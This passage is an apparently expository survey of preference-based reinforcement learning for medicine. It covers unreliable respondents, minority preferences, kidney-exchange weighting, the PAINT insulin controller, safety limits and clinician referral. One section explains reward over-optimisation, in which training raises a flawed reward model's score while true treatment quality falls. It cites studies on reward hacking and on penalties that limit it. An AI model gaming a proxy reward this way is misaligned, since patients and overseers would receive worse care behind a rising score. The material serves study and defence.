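| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero makes the method follow the majority, even when the majority is wrong. With ten respondents, it found the right sign about 99% of the time when reliable respondents outnumbered reversed ones.

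On a simulated robot-arm task with one reversed respondent out of four, the agent trained with Hosseini and colleagues' method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME, the filter described earlier, succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE, the standard method they extended, almost never succeeded. RIME is designed to filter out individual wrong answers, not to handle a person who is always wrong. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, a reversed respondent helped more than a guessing one. The score was 533 with two reliable respondents, two guessers and one reversed respondent, and 263 when a third guesser replaced the reversed respondent.

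All these respondents were simulated, and they reversed every answer. When a simulated respondent reversed only some answers, the method's trust in them settled near zero or slightly above it, and the method mostly ignored them. It would also mostly ignore a patient who sometimes misreads the scale, so it is better to find the misunderstanding and ask again.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

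A team can also estimate reliability from how often people agree, without known answers or a reward model. Suppose three clinicians answer the same yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. The first two agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. Doubling each figure and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If the right answer is equally often yes and no, each result is the product of the two clinicians' scores, where a clinician's score is twice their accuracy minus 1. The first clinician's score is then the square root of 0.48 × 0.16/0.12, which is 0.8, so their accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 60% for the third.

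The calculation works equally well if all three scores are negative, so it also needs the assumption that most people are right more often than wrong.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies this idea to larger groups. It uses the Spectral Meta-Learner, a 2014 method that calculates how every pair of people's answers vary together and finds the weights, one per person, that best explain the pattern (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). The weighted vote becomes the label for training the reward model.

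In simulated groups of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom made errors 15% to 40% of the time, the weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of groups. The improvement was usually under four percentage points and was largest when some people were much more reliable than others. In three simulated walking and running tasks, agents trained on the weighted labels performed better when the labels came from a group where weighting improved accuracy by about four points, but their performance barely changed when weighting had little effect on the labels.

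These results are less useful for a project with patients, because everyone has to answer every question and each patient can give only a few dozen answers. Chhan and colleagues leave sparser data and human respondents to future work. Hosseini and colleagues gave each simulated respondent different pairs and relied on the shared reward model to connect them. Each person then answers fewer questions, but their proof that the data determine the reward, up to its sign and an added constant, requires people's questions to overlap. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a small common set of questions and vary the rest.

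### Choosing whom to ask

If the team knows each person's reliability, it can choose the respondent as well as the question. In the example of the two doses, an answer from the clinician with β = 2 provides 0.47 bits of information, compared with 0.04 bits from the clinician with β = 0.5, so the first clinician is worth asking even if their time costs several times as much.

The less reliable person is sometimes the better choice. Suppose the team already knows that A is better and wants to know whether the gap is 3 or 5. The clinician with β = 2 will pick A more than 99% of the time in either case. The one with β = 0.5 will pick A 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 92% if it is 5, so the team can use how often they err to estimate the gap.

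Hosseini and colleagues describe earlier research that chose among respondents of known reliability by the expected value of their answers. They suggest using learned trust in the same way. This could save experts a lot of time on questions of fact, but it would be a mistake on questions of value, because the method would keep returning to people who agree with the current reward and stop asking those who don't.

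### When a minority looks unreliable

Both methods can reverse a minority's answers. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 people training a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups at roughly zero, with the four on the negative side. A negative weight reverses a person's answers, so a single pooled vote would have counted those four as voting against high jumps.

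Chhan and colleagues propose using the weights to find such groups and learn a reward for each. In a larger simulation with 110 people in the majority and 40 in the minority, an automatic clustering method separated the groups fairly reliably. Combining the answers within each group then gave labels that were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

The clustering separated the groups only when it used behaviour from early in training, when the robot tended either to run or to jump and the groups disagreed. Later the robot did both well or both badly, so the groups gave the same answers and the clustering found only one group. Similarly, patients who value tremor control and patients who value mental clarity will look identical if every question compares a treatment that improves both with one that improves neither. The questions have to include the trade-offs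 on which people may differ.

Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers is appropriate only when everyone shares the same underlying objective, because it could otherwise override valid preferences. Their method has no way to check this condition, but a team can add two kinds of question that help:

| Respondent | Agrees with the majority on trade-offs | Gives the same answer when asked again | Right when one option is better in every way |
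|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | About half the time | About half the time | About half the time |
| Reads the scale upside down | Rarely | Usually | Rarely |
| Has different priorities | Half the time or less | Usually | Usually |

The last column is the most useful, because someone with unusual priorities will still prefer a treatment that is better in every respect. These checks can miss narrower mistakes, so the team also needs to ask people for their reasons. For example, a patient who wrongly believes that one drug's side effect is permanent could pass every check and still give misleading answers about that drug.

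### What pooling does to different values

Suppose 60% of patients would choose one treatment over another with probability 0.9, and the other 40% would do so with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to it gives a reward difference of 0.32, which looks like near indifference, although neither group is indifferent. The difference is 2.20 for the first group and −2.20 for the second.

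A policy that maximises the pooled reward will give everyone the treatment. A randomly chosen patient would then have a 58% chance of preferring what they got. If the policy gave each group the option that group favours, the chance would be 90%.

Asking each person twice reveals the problem. If everyone had the same 58% chance of choosing the treatment, the two answers would match 51% of the time, but with the two groups they would match 82% of the time. Collecting more answers, each from a different anonymous person, would not reveal it, because a single group that chooses the treatment 58% of the time would produce the same data. A project should therefore store an identifier for each respondent with every answer. Chhan and colleagues note that public preference datasets typically leave these identifiers out.

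### Alternatives to pooling

The simplest alternative is to divide respondents into clusters and fit a reward model to each. This is easy to explain, but it forces everyone into one of a few types, and a small group with unusual priorities may be grouped with a larger one.

A mixture model instead gives each person a probability of belonging to each type. In the example, a patient who chooses the treatment once has a 93% chance of belonging to the first group, and one who chooses it twice has a 99% chance. Another version lets people's weights vary continuously and estimates their average and spread. Either kind of model can provide a starting guess for a new patient, which the patient's own answers then correct.

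A personal reward model uses only one person's answers, so other people's preferences cannot outweigh theirs. This makes it attractive for choosing that person's own treatment, but it needs many answers. In the kidney study described earlier, sixty comparisons gave imprecise estimates of eight weights, and few patients will answer that many.

None of these models determines which policy to choose when one policy must apply to everyone, as in allocating donor organs. That requires an explicit voting rule, and different rules give different results. Suppose 60% of people score three policies 10, 7 and 0, and the other 40% score them 0, 7 and 10. If people vote for their first choice, the first policy wins. The average scores are 6, 7 and 4, so averaging selects the second policy, a compromise. So does a max-min rule, which makes the worst-off group's score as high as possible. If everyone scored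 the compromise at 5 instead of 7, averaging would select the first policy, while max-min would still select the compromise.

Averaging rewards across people and maximizing the lowest person's reward (max-min) both assume that rewards are on the same scale for everyone. Pairwise comparisons don't establish this, because it is hard to separate the size of a person's rewards from β, which measures how consistently they choose the option they prefer. A majority vote doesn't need a common scale, but it ignores how strongly the minority objects. Choosing among these rules is a political decision, and the people affected should know which one the designers chose.

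### Kidney exchange: from lay comparisons to patient weights

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm usually looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but several sets often tie. For example, one patient with blood type A may have a donor with type B, while two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. Only one of the two type B patients can take part, and the standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

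Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used lay people's judgements to break such ties. They asked 100 online participants to name four characteristics that should affect who gets a kidney and four that should not. Age was the most common answer, with 80 people saying it should count and 10 saying it should not, although the researchers had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, came next, followed by general health. The researchers used these three and dropped the rest, including dependants, which only 18 people had suggested.

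They then described eight imaginary patients, and another 289 people compared all 28 pairs. A Bradley–Terry model turned the 8,092 answers into one score per patient:

| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
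| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Under the model, the probability that a respondent chooses one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of their scores. The top patient scores 1 and the second scores 0.236, so the model predicts that respondents will choose the top patient 1/1.236, or 81%, of the time. This means only that few people would choose the second patient, and not, as Freedman and colleagues point out, that saving the first is more than four times as important.

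For this reason, and because nobody had compared saving two patients with saving three, the scores never reduce the number of transplants. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then maximises the total score of the recipients while keeping the number at that maximum.

The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with each algorithm. Both matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard algorithm matched every type of patient at about that rate, while the new one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change due to the public's judgements was among patients who were already hard to match because they had blood type O or a donor with type AB.

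The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the exact scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. Errors in the size of a preference can be dangerous when a treatment involves a gamble, but they do much less harm when the scores only break ties.

Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and did not recommend using the weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not have represented the public, and had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Each characteristic had only two levels, so the survey did not measure how participants would prioritize a 50-year-old. Freedman and colleagues wanted patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to help set any weights used in practice. They also noted that leaving out characteristics most participants considered unacceptable to use,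 such as race, does not rule out subtler bias.

### Keeping the disagreement in the algorithm

A single set of scores always ranks the same type of patient first, although some of the 289 participants did not. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), used the same answers to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer varied across people. Whenever a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a set of weights at random from the estimated distribution and used them to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represented a random member of the surveyed group, not the donor.

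Freedman compared the algorithms by each recipient's place in the ranking implied by the drawn weights, from 1 for the most preferred type to 8 for the least. The median rank across 50 simulations was 3.24 with varied weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three algorithms again matched about 62% of patients. The varied weights still favoured the popular types, but less strongly than the single scores did.

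The improvement in rank is partly due to the test's design, because the new algorithm chose matches using the same drawn weights that were then used to evaluate them. The change in who received kidneys is more informative. Under the single scores, patients of the most popular type almost always got a match, while the varied weights allowed more patients of other types to be matched. Whether that is fairer depends on whether a minority's views should sometimes decide the outcome or the majority's always should.

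### How people reason about kidneys

The original algorithm gave each of the eight patient types its own score, but the follow-up assumed that people add up weighted characteristics, as many models of moral judgement do. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public to find out how they decide. Each person discussed which characteristics should matter, then made three choices between two patients and explained each one.

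Ten of the 20 people applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because losing a parent is an enormous loss whether there is one child or two. A linear model must give the second child the same weight as the first. Several people, who had heard that patients survive on dialysis for an average of 5 to 10 years, thought waiting time mattered only once it reached that range.

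Others gave a characteristic more or less weight depending on the rest of the case. Two said that a patient's children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were similar in other ways. Some people ignored small differences, and some decided hard cases on a single characteristic, which differed from person to person. Given the same two patients, one participant decided by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients.

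The same characteristic could also reflect different values. Some participants took waiting time as a measure of urgency, others as suffering already endured, and others as a place in a queue that deserved respect. Past drinking could be a predictor of how well someone would look after a new kidney, or a reason to hold them responsible for their illness. A learned weight does not show which reason a person had, but the reason determines how the weight should change when, for example, a former drinker has completed treatment.

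Four participants changed their minds about a characteristic while explaining themselves, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight.

The interviews are good evidence that simple models misdescribe people's reasoning, but they do not measure how often such models mispredict people's choices, because Keswani and colleagues did not fit any models to the answers. They also chose two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them, so the cases were unusually hard. People's explanations may also differ from what determined their choices. A designer could add features such as "has any dependants" to a linear model, but people used different thresholds, which is a further argument for personal models.

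### Treatment rules that use each patient's priorities

An exchange needs one rule for everyone, but two patients with the same illness can have different treatments. Someone with epilepsy who needs to drive may accept drowsiness in return for fewer seizures, while a student may accept more seizures to stay alert.

Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, combine two outcomes into one score:

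U = Φ(H)F + (1 − Φ(H))S.

F measures how well the treatment works and S measures side effects, both scored so that higher is better. H is the patient's preference, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose drug X scores 8 for seizure control and 3 for mental clarity, while drug Y scores 5 and 7:

| H | Weight on seizure control | Score of X | Score of Y |
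|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The recommendation switches from Y to X when the weight on seizure control passes 0.57.

The method estimates each patient's H from a questionnaire, using a logistic curve for each question that relates H to the chance of agreeing. In one of the simulated questionnaires, a patient with H = 0 had a 78% chance of agreeing with the seventh question and one with H = −1 had a 16% chance, so the answer was very informative. For the sixth question the chances were 60% and 56%, so the answer revealed almost nothing. The method alternates between estimating the curves and estimating the patients' preferences until both converge. It then grows a decision tree that assigns treatments, working backwards from the last stage of care. A patient's preference can change between stages.

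With 300 simulated patients and two treatments, Zhong and Wang's method found the better treatment for 87% of patients, compared with 71% for an earlier preference-based method. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 97% and 77%. With two stages and three treatments at each, guessing would find the best sequence for 11% of patients. Their method found it for about 92% when a decision tree could represent the best rule and about 83% when it could not.

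The test gave APP-RL an advantage over the earlier method because the best rule was a decision tree. More importantly, the best treatment depended on only two of the patient's characteristics, and the researchers had adjusted the simulated outcomes so that it was best whatever the patient's priorities. The tree also divided patients by their characteristics and used preferences only to score outcomes while it was growing, so two patients with identical characteristics and opposite priorities would have received the same drug. A team that wants the rule to respond to stated priorities should let the tree divide patients by those priorities as well, and test it on patients who differ only in their priorities.

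Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, allow any number of outcomes. Each patient has a list of weights E that add up to 1, and the value of a list of outcomes Y is E · Y. The method never observes E, but it can estimate the expected value of treatment a for a patient with recorded history h as

(average of E given h) · (average of Y given h and a).

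The method estimates patients' preferences from questionnaires, rankings and satisfaction ratings, and the effects of treatment from treatment records. Estimating the two separately is valid only if the recorded history captures every way in which preferences affect treatment and results. If patients who care most about physical function also exercise more, and the records don't reflect this, the method may attribute the effect of exercise to a drug.

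This approach also uses the uncertainty about a patient's weights. For drugs X and Y, suppose there is a 60% chance that the patient puts a weight of 0.6 on seizure control and a 40% chance that the weight is 0.1. X is slightly better if the weight is 0.6, by 6.0 to 5.8, and much worse if it is 0.1, by 3.5 to 6.8. The *modal* policy picks the drug most likely to be best, which is X. The *mean* policy uses the average weight of 0.4 and picks Y, by 6.2 to 5.0. The *robust* policy compares the worst plausible result of each drug and also picks Y. Y looks like the sensible choice here, and the example shows why the modal policy is risky when a wrong guess would seriously harm the patient.

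Zitovsky and colleagues modelled their simulations on BEST, a two-stage trial of treatments for chronic back pain that was expected to include at least 600 patients. In its preference questionnaire, patients make 12 choices between pairs of scenarios. They also rank three outcomes and rate their satisfaction with treatment. In the simulations, the method outperformed existing preference-based methods, a simple combination of the outcomes, and a policy that maximised patients' last reported satisfaction. The patients were simulated here too, so neither method has yet been shown to give real patients care they prefer.

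Patients can compare descriptions of outcomes, as they do in the BEST questionnaire, and a reward model can learn from their answers. Zitovsky and colleagues argue that preference-based reinforcement learning is incompatible with clinical trials, because each patient goes through only one course of treatment and cannot compare it with another. Their objection applies only to comparisons between treatments that a patient has experienced.

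Both methods use weighted sums, so a large enough gain in one outcome can make up for a loss in another. If a patient would refuse any treatment likely to cause confusion, however well it controls pain, the team should rule out such treatments before comparing the scores of the rest.

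## Training a treatment policy within safety limits

Training steers the policy towards the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, even where the score is mistaken. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the true quality of the behaviour falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

### How over-optimisation happens

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs an example with three options, which could be treatment plans. Ordinary practice produces plans A and B 49% of the time each and plan C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model weights quality at 60% and an irrelevant feature, on which C does best, at 40%, so its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

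Among plans from ordinary practice, score and quality have a correlation of 0.88, so a team that checked the reward model on them would probably be satisfied. But suppose a system draws several plans from ordinary practice and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Plans drawn | Chance of ending up with C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
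| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Mild selection improves care because it mostly replaces B with A. Stronger selection finds the rare plan C, and quality ends far below where it started. The team can't see the last column because its only measure of quality is the reward model.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the harm comes from reward model errors that favour the behaviour training is moving towards, so an imperfect reward model does not always cause it.

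*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* estimates how far from its starting point a policy is worth training. If K is the distance from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, and M is the number of comparisons, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. By this rule, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 about doubles the useful distance and multiplies the achievable improvement by about 1.4. The experiments confirmed the slow growth with M, but a large reward model judged all the comparisons, and the text was not specifically medical.

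Asking people to compare new examples of the trained policy's behaviour can reveal some of the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these comparisons slow over-optimisation, although each further round helps less. In medicine, people can only compare predictions of a new policy's behaviour until someone treats a patient with it.

### Learning from records alone

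Letting an agent try out doses on patients would be too dangerous, so medical projects usually rely on offline reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on records of past treatment. But if the agent misjudges a treatment that nobody in the records received, training can't expose the error.

Suppose the usual treatment has a value of 6, and 20 treatments absent from the records each have a value of 5. The agent estimates the usual treatment accurately, but its estimates for the others have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those 20 estimates will be about 6.9 on average, so the agent will usually choose an untried treatment that is worse. In a video game, the agent would try the action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns only from records gets no new result to correct the error.

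Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Part of the bound depends on how well the records cover what the best policy would do. The coverage measure is at most the largest ratio between how often the best policy would reach a situation and take a particular action there, and how often the recorded clinicians did. If the best policy would reach a situation and give a particular drug 30% of the time, and clinicians did so 1% of the time, the ratio is 30. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so offsetting a ratio of 30 could take 900 times as many records.

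### PAINT, an insulin controller that patients can adjust

A policy that stays close to established care avoids many of these untested actions. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, combined this idea with patients' preferences in a controller called PAINT, developed mainly at the University of Bristol. It is for people with type 1 diabetes who use a device that adjusts their insulin automatically. It works as follows:

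1. The patient looks at a chart of their own past glucose readings, meals and insulin doses, and draws a line beneath it between −1 and +1. The line is high where the controller came close to what the patient wants. This is the reward sketching described earlier.
2. A neural network learns to predict the height of the line from the readings and doses, by minimising the squared error. It then scores the rest of the patient's records.
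3. Separately, the system trains a safe policy on the records, using a clinical measure of glucose risk as the reward. The patient's drawing has no influence on this policy.
4. The system retrains the policy on the patient's scores, with a penalty for departing from the safe policy's doses.
5. The patient moves a slider to set how strongly the preference counts.

Emerson and colleagues chose drawing because comparisons of whole days, as explained earlier, don't show which doses earned the reward.

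The measure in step 3, the Magni risk function, is close to zero when blood glucose is 140 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). It rises to 25 at 70 mg/dL, the bottom of the healthy range, and to 56 at 50 mg/dL. It rises more slowly above 140 mg/dL, to about 3 at 180 mg/dL, the top of the range, and 18 at 250 mg/dL.

In step 4, training looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over the recorded situations, of

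λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π_safe(s))².

- s is the situation, which includes recent glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrates.
- π(s) is the dose the personalised policy gives, and π_safe(s) is the dose the safe policy would give.
- Q(s, π(s)) is the total future reward expected from giving that dose now and following the policy afterwards, according to the patient's scores.
- λ is the slider. At zero, only the penalty remains, so the policy copies the safe one.

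Suppose the safe policy gives 1.0 unit an hour, and Q is highest at 1.4 units and falls with the square of the distance from it. The personalised dose is then (1.4λ + 1.0)/(λ + 1), which is 1.2 units when λ is 1 and 1.32 when λ is 4. If the patient's scores imply that more insulin is always better, Q has no peak. If Q rises linearly with the dose, the increase over the safe dose is proportional to λ and has no upper limit, because the penalty discourages large departures from the safe policy but doesn't forbid them.

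Training on a risk measure does not prove that a policy is safe, so the policy that Emerson and colleagues call verifiably safe also needs its own testing.

### What the PAINT experiments found

Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT on three virtual patients, an adult, an adolescent and a child, in a simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal testing of glucose controllers. No patient has used PAINT in a trial. The preference labels came from formulas, such as one that scored a reading 1 if it was in the healthy range and 0 otherwise. Each virtual patient had about six months of records, of which the researchers usually labelled three weeks. They compared PAINT with a PID controller, a standard type in commercial devices, which sets the dose from how far glucose is from a target and how it has been changing.

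One experiment asked both controllers to aim for particular glucose levels. PAINT matched the standard controller's average glucose to within 5 mg/dL each time. The table gives PAINT's risk score, rounded to the nearest hundred, and how it compares with the standard controller's:

| Glucose target (mg/dL) | PAINT's risk score | Difference from the standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| None requested | 20,700 | Under 1% lower |
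| 100 | 33,400 | 3% lower |
| 120 | 22,800 | 20% lower |
| 140 | 17,600 | 25% lower |
| 160 | 18,800 | 4% higher |
| 180 | 22,900 | 9% lower |
| 200 | 34,200 | 5% lower |

Emerson and colleagues report a 15% reduction in risk across common glucose goals. Their published averages are 9% lower than the standard controller's across these goals, and 17% lower across three broader goals: more time in the healthy range, less time below it, and steadier glucose.

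But a request for 100 mg/dL raised PAINT's own risk score by 62%, from about 20,700 to 33,400. The penalty limits the patient's influence, but a preference can still make treatment more dangerous. Many patients might ask for 100 mg/dL because it sounds healthy, without knowing how many more lows it would cause. The slider should therefore show the predicted number of lows at each setting.

With only 1,000 labelled readings, or about two days of data, PAINT did better on all three broader goals than the policy without feedback. It also kept working when the researchers reversed 80% of the labels. They suggest that offline training keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which already served these goals. If so, the result is reassuring about safety but weak evidence that PAINT learns what patients want, because a policy that followed the labels closely should have got worse when most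 of them were wrong.

The results also depended on what the labels scored. Two formulas that scored glucose readings to increase time in range raised it by about 4 percentage points, with risk scores of 17,560 and 20,430. A third, which rewarded more insulin, raised it by 6.4 points but had a risk score of 24,180. Three other formulas all reduced time below the range by the same amount, but the one that rewarded less insulin had a risk score of 28,480, compared with 23,420 and 22,310 for the two that scored readings. These results are a further reason to ask patients about outcomes rather than doses.

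When the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before meals, PAINT gave the extra insulin after meals instead. Time in range after meals still rose from 33% to 44%, so a patient who had asked for earlier insulin would have got better readings from a policy that did not follow the request. Because the recorded doses had varied only half as much before meals as after them, the records held little information about what an early dose would do.

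### Limiting where the policy leads

PAINT's penalty applies to each dose separately, but small changes can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained insulin policies in a similar simulator with a deliberately flawed reward that prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the original policy's, yet typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range.

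They compared a penalty on differences in actions with a penalty on differences in the situations and actions that the policy reaches over time. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better for the patient:

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Flawed reward, penalty on situations and actions reached | −47.6 |
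| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on actions prevented the disaster but did not improve on the original policy. The other penalty recovered most of what training on the true reward would have achieved. Both results are the best from several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward, as a medical team does not.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the original policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the original policy. Then

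true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how much more often the new policy does things that the original one rarely did. In the example of the three treatment plans, r is 0.88. The formula guarantees that average quality rises by at least 0.08 when the system draws four plans and by at least 0.02 when it draws 16. With 100 plans, quality could fall by up to 0.30 under the formula, and it actually falls by 0.28. A team could estimate r from expert-checked labels, but it would also have to predict which situations the new policy will lead to. That was much easier with the simulator than it would be with hospital records.

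### Hard limits

A hard limit forbids an action however high its score. For example, an insulin pump could block any dose above a set maximum, or any dose when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Such limits have to cover combinations of doses, because insulin stays active for up to four hours and several permitted doses can be dangerous together. A limit on the total insulin still active in the body would prevent this.

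Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. That is partly true, but identifying a dangerous dose is often easier than identifying the best one, and clinicians can identify a dangerous dose without knowing what a patient values.

Hard limits can also block good treatment. A glucose sensor can give a false low reading when someone sleeps on it, and the controller then wrongly cuts the insulin. Emerson and colleagues used labels that rewarded extra insulin during sudden changes in the readings, and glucose became slightly steadier. But a real fall can look the same, and extra insulin would then make it worse. A limit that stops insulin at low readings prevents that harm but causes some high glucose when the readings are false. It seems right to keep the limit in place until a second measurement shows that the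 reading was false.

### Safety as a separate objective

Some harms have no simple threshold, such as a chatbot reply that encourages a patient's false belief. For these, a team can train a separate reward model for safety and combine it with the one for preferences. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, after surveying 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder. Empathy was the top priority for 63% of them. The survey did not include safety, so the researchers added safety as an objective themselves.

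The researchers had GPT-5, a language model, simulate 100 patients based on the survey and rank the chatbot's replies for empathy and for safety, rather than asking the patients themselves. They trained a small language model on these rankings and compared it with several others on 600 test questions. When they trained it for empathy alone, it won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. With equal weights on the two, it won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. These are win rates against other models, so the 62.6% does not mean that 62.6% of the replies were safe.

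The safety advantage shrank as the researchers added objectives. A version trained on safety plus five qualities that patients value won 52.3% of its safety comparisons, while the untrained model won 46.8%, and a direct comparison found no statistically significant difference between them. In a weighted sum, gains on each added objective can offset a loss of safety. Beikzadeh and colleagues argue that safety must be a hard constraint and call for crisis detection and escalation, but their training method trades safety against the other goals.

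GPT-5 also judged the test, so any systematic error in its safety judgments would have affected both the training and the results. Six clinicians checked 100 questions and preferred the replies of the model trained on all six objectives to the untrained model's, on safety and on everything else they rated. But they agreed only weakly about which reply was safer (kappa 0.18), so "safe" needs a written definition before anyone trains a model on it.

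### Pessimism where the models are unsure

Pace and colleagues make the agent assume the worst about what it doesn't know. They train several reward models and several models of how patients respond, each on a different resample of the data. Training then maximises

R − λ_R u_R − λ_T u_T,

where R is the average predicted reward, u_R is the largest disagreement between the reward models, and u_T is the largest disagreement about what the treatment will do, converted into units of reward. The two λs set the degree of caution.

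Suppose a familiar treatment scores 6, with disagreements of 0.5 and 0.5, and an unfamiliar one scores 8, with disagreements of 2 and 3. With both λs at 1, subtracting the disagreements leaves the familiar treatment with the higher score, 5 to 3. In a small test problem, performance dropped when Pace and colleagues removed this caution from the final policy.

Their method also uses the models to choose questions. It simulates the courses of treatment that would result from policies that could plausibly be the best, and asks the respondent to compare them. This avoids showing anyone a real patient's records. In a sepsis simulation, the method needed about 225 answers to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, compared with about 640 when the questions were the most uncertain pairs from the records. The answers came from a simulated respondent, and even 225 is more than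 a sick patient is likely to give.

Pessimism protects only against errors on which the models disagree. If every respondent missed the low glucose reading on a misleading chart, all the reward models would learn the same mistake, and u_R would be small. Pessimism can also keep a policy from adopting a better treatment that rarely appears in the records, though this caution is usually right until someone has tested the treatment.

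### Referring the case to a clinician

The system can also hand over the decision when the models disagree strongly, when a hard limit blocks the preferred action, or when the patient asks. It needs a safe default until someone responds, such as the dose the safe policy would give.

Referral works only if there are enough people to respond. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If it refers 1% of them, staff get about three alerts a day per patient, or nearly 600 in a clinic with 200 patients. Staff who receive that many will start approving them without looking.

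### Who should set the limits

| Limit | Who should set it | What they should base it on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose and active insulin | Clinicians and the device's engineers | How insulin acts, and results from trials |
| Acceptable chance of a severe low | The patient, up to a ceiling set by clinicians | The patient's values, and the danger to others, for example when driving |
| Range of the preference slider | Clinicians | Tests of the policy at both ends of the range |
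| Degree of pessimism | The machine-learning team, with clinicians | How well the models' disagreement predicted their errors on unused records |
| When to refer | The clinical service that will respond | The harm a delay could do, and how many alerts staff can handle |

A patient should be free to make any limit stricter, even if clinicians consider the risk acceptable.

Limits that protect against physical harm should not be learned from the answers that trained the reward model. In the earlier glucose example, one answer made the reward model penalize dangerous lows less, and a limit learned from the same answer would have loosened too. If the reward model is dangerously wrong 5% of the time and an independent limit fails 5% of the time, both fail together in 0.25% of cases, but this can rise to 5% if the same mistake causes both failures. Ordinary comparisons also include few severe events,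 so they provide little information about where to set the limit.

### Inferring preferences from clinical notes

Offline training needs scores for thousands of recorded courses of treatment, and few projects can afford to have people compare them. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, from April 2026, uses the discharge summaries that doctors had already written. The data covered 25,370 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital:

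1. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. It also gave a relevance score between 0 and 1 for how much the summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis.
2. The researchers paired courses with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. They fitted a reward model with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss. Each pair's weight was the difference in scores multiplied by both relevance scores, so courses scored 5 and 2, with relevance of 0.9 and 0.8, had a weight of 3 × 0.72 = 2.16.
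4. An offline algorithm used the learned reward to train a policy that chose among five levels of fluids and five of drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours for up to three days.

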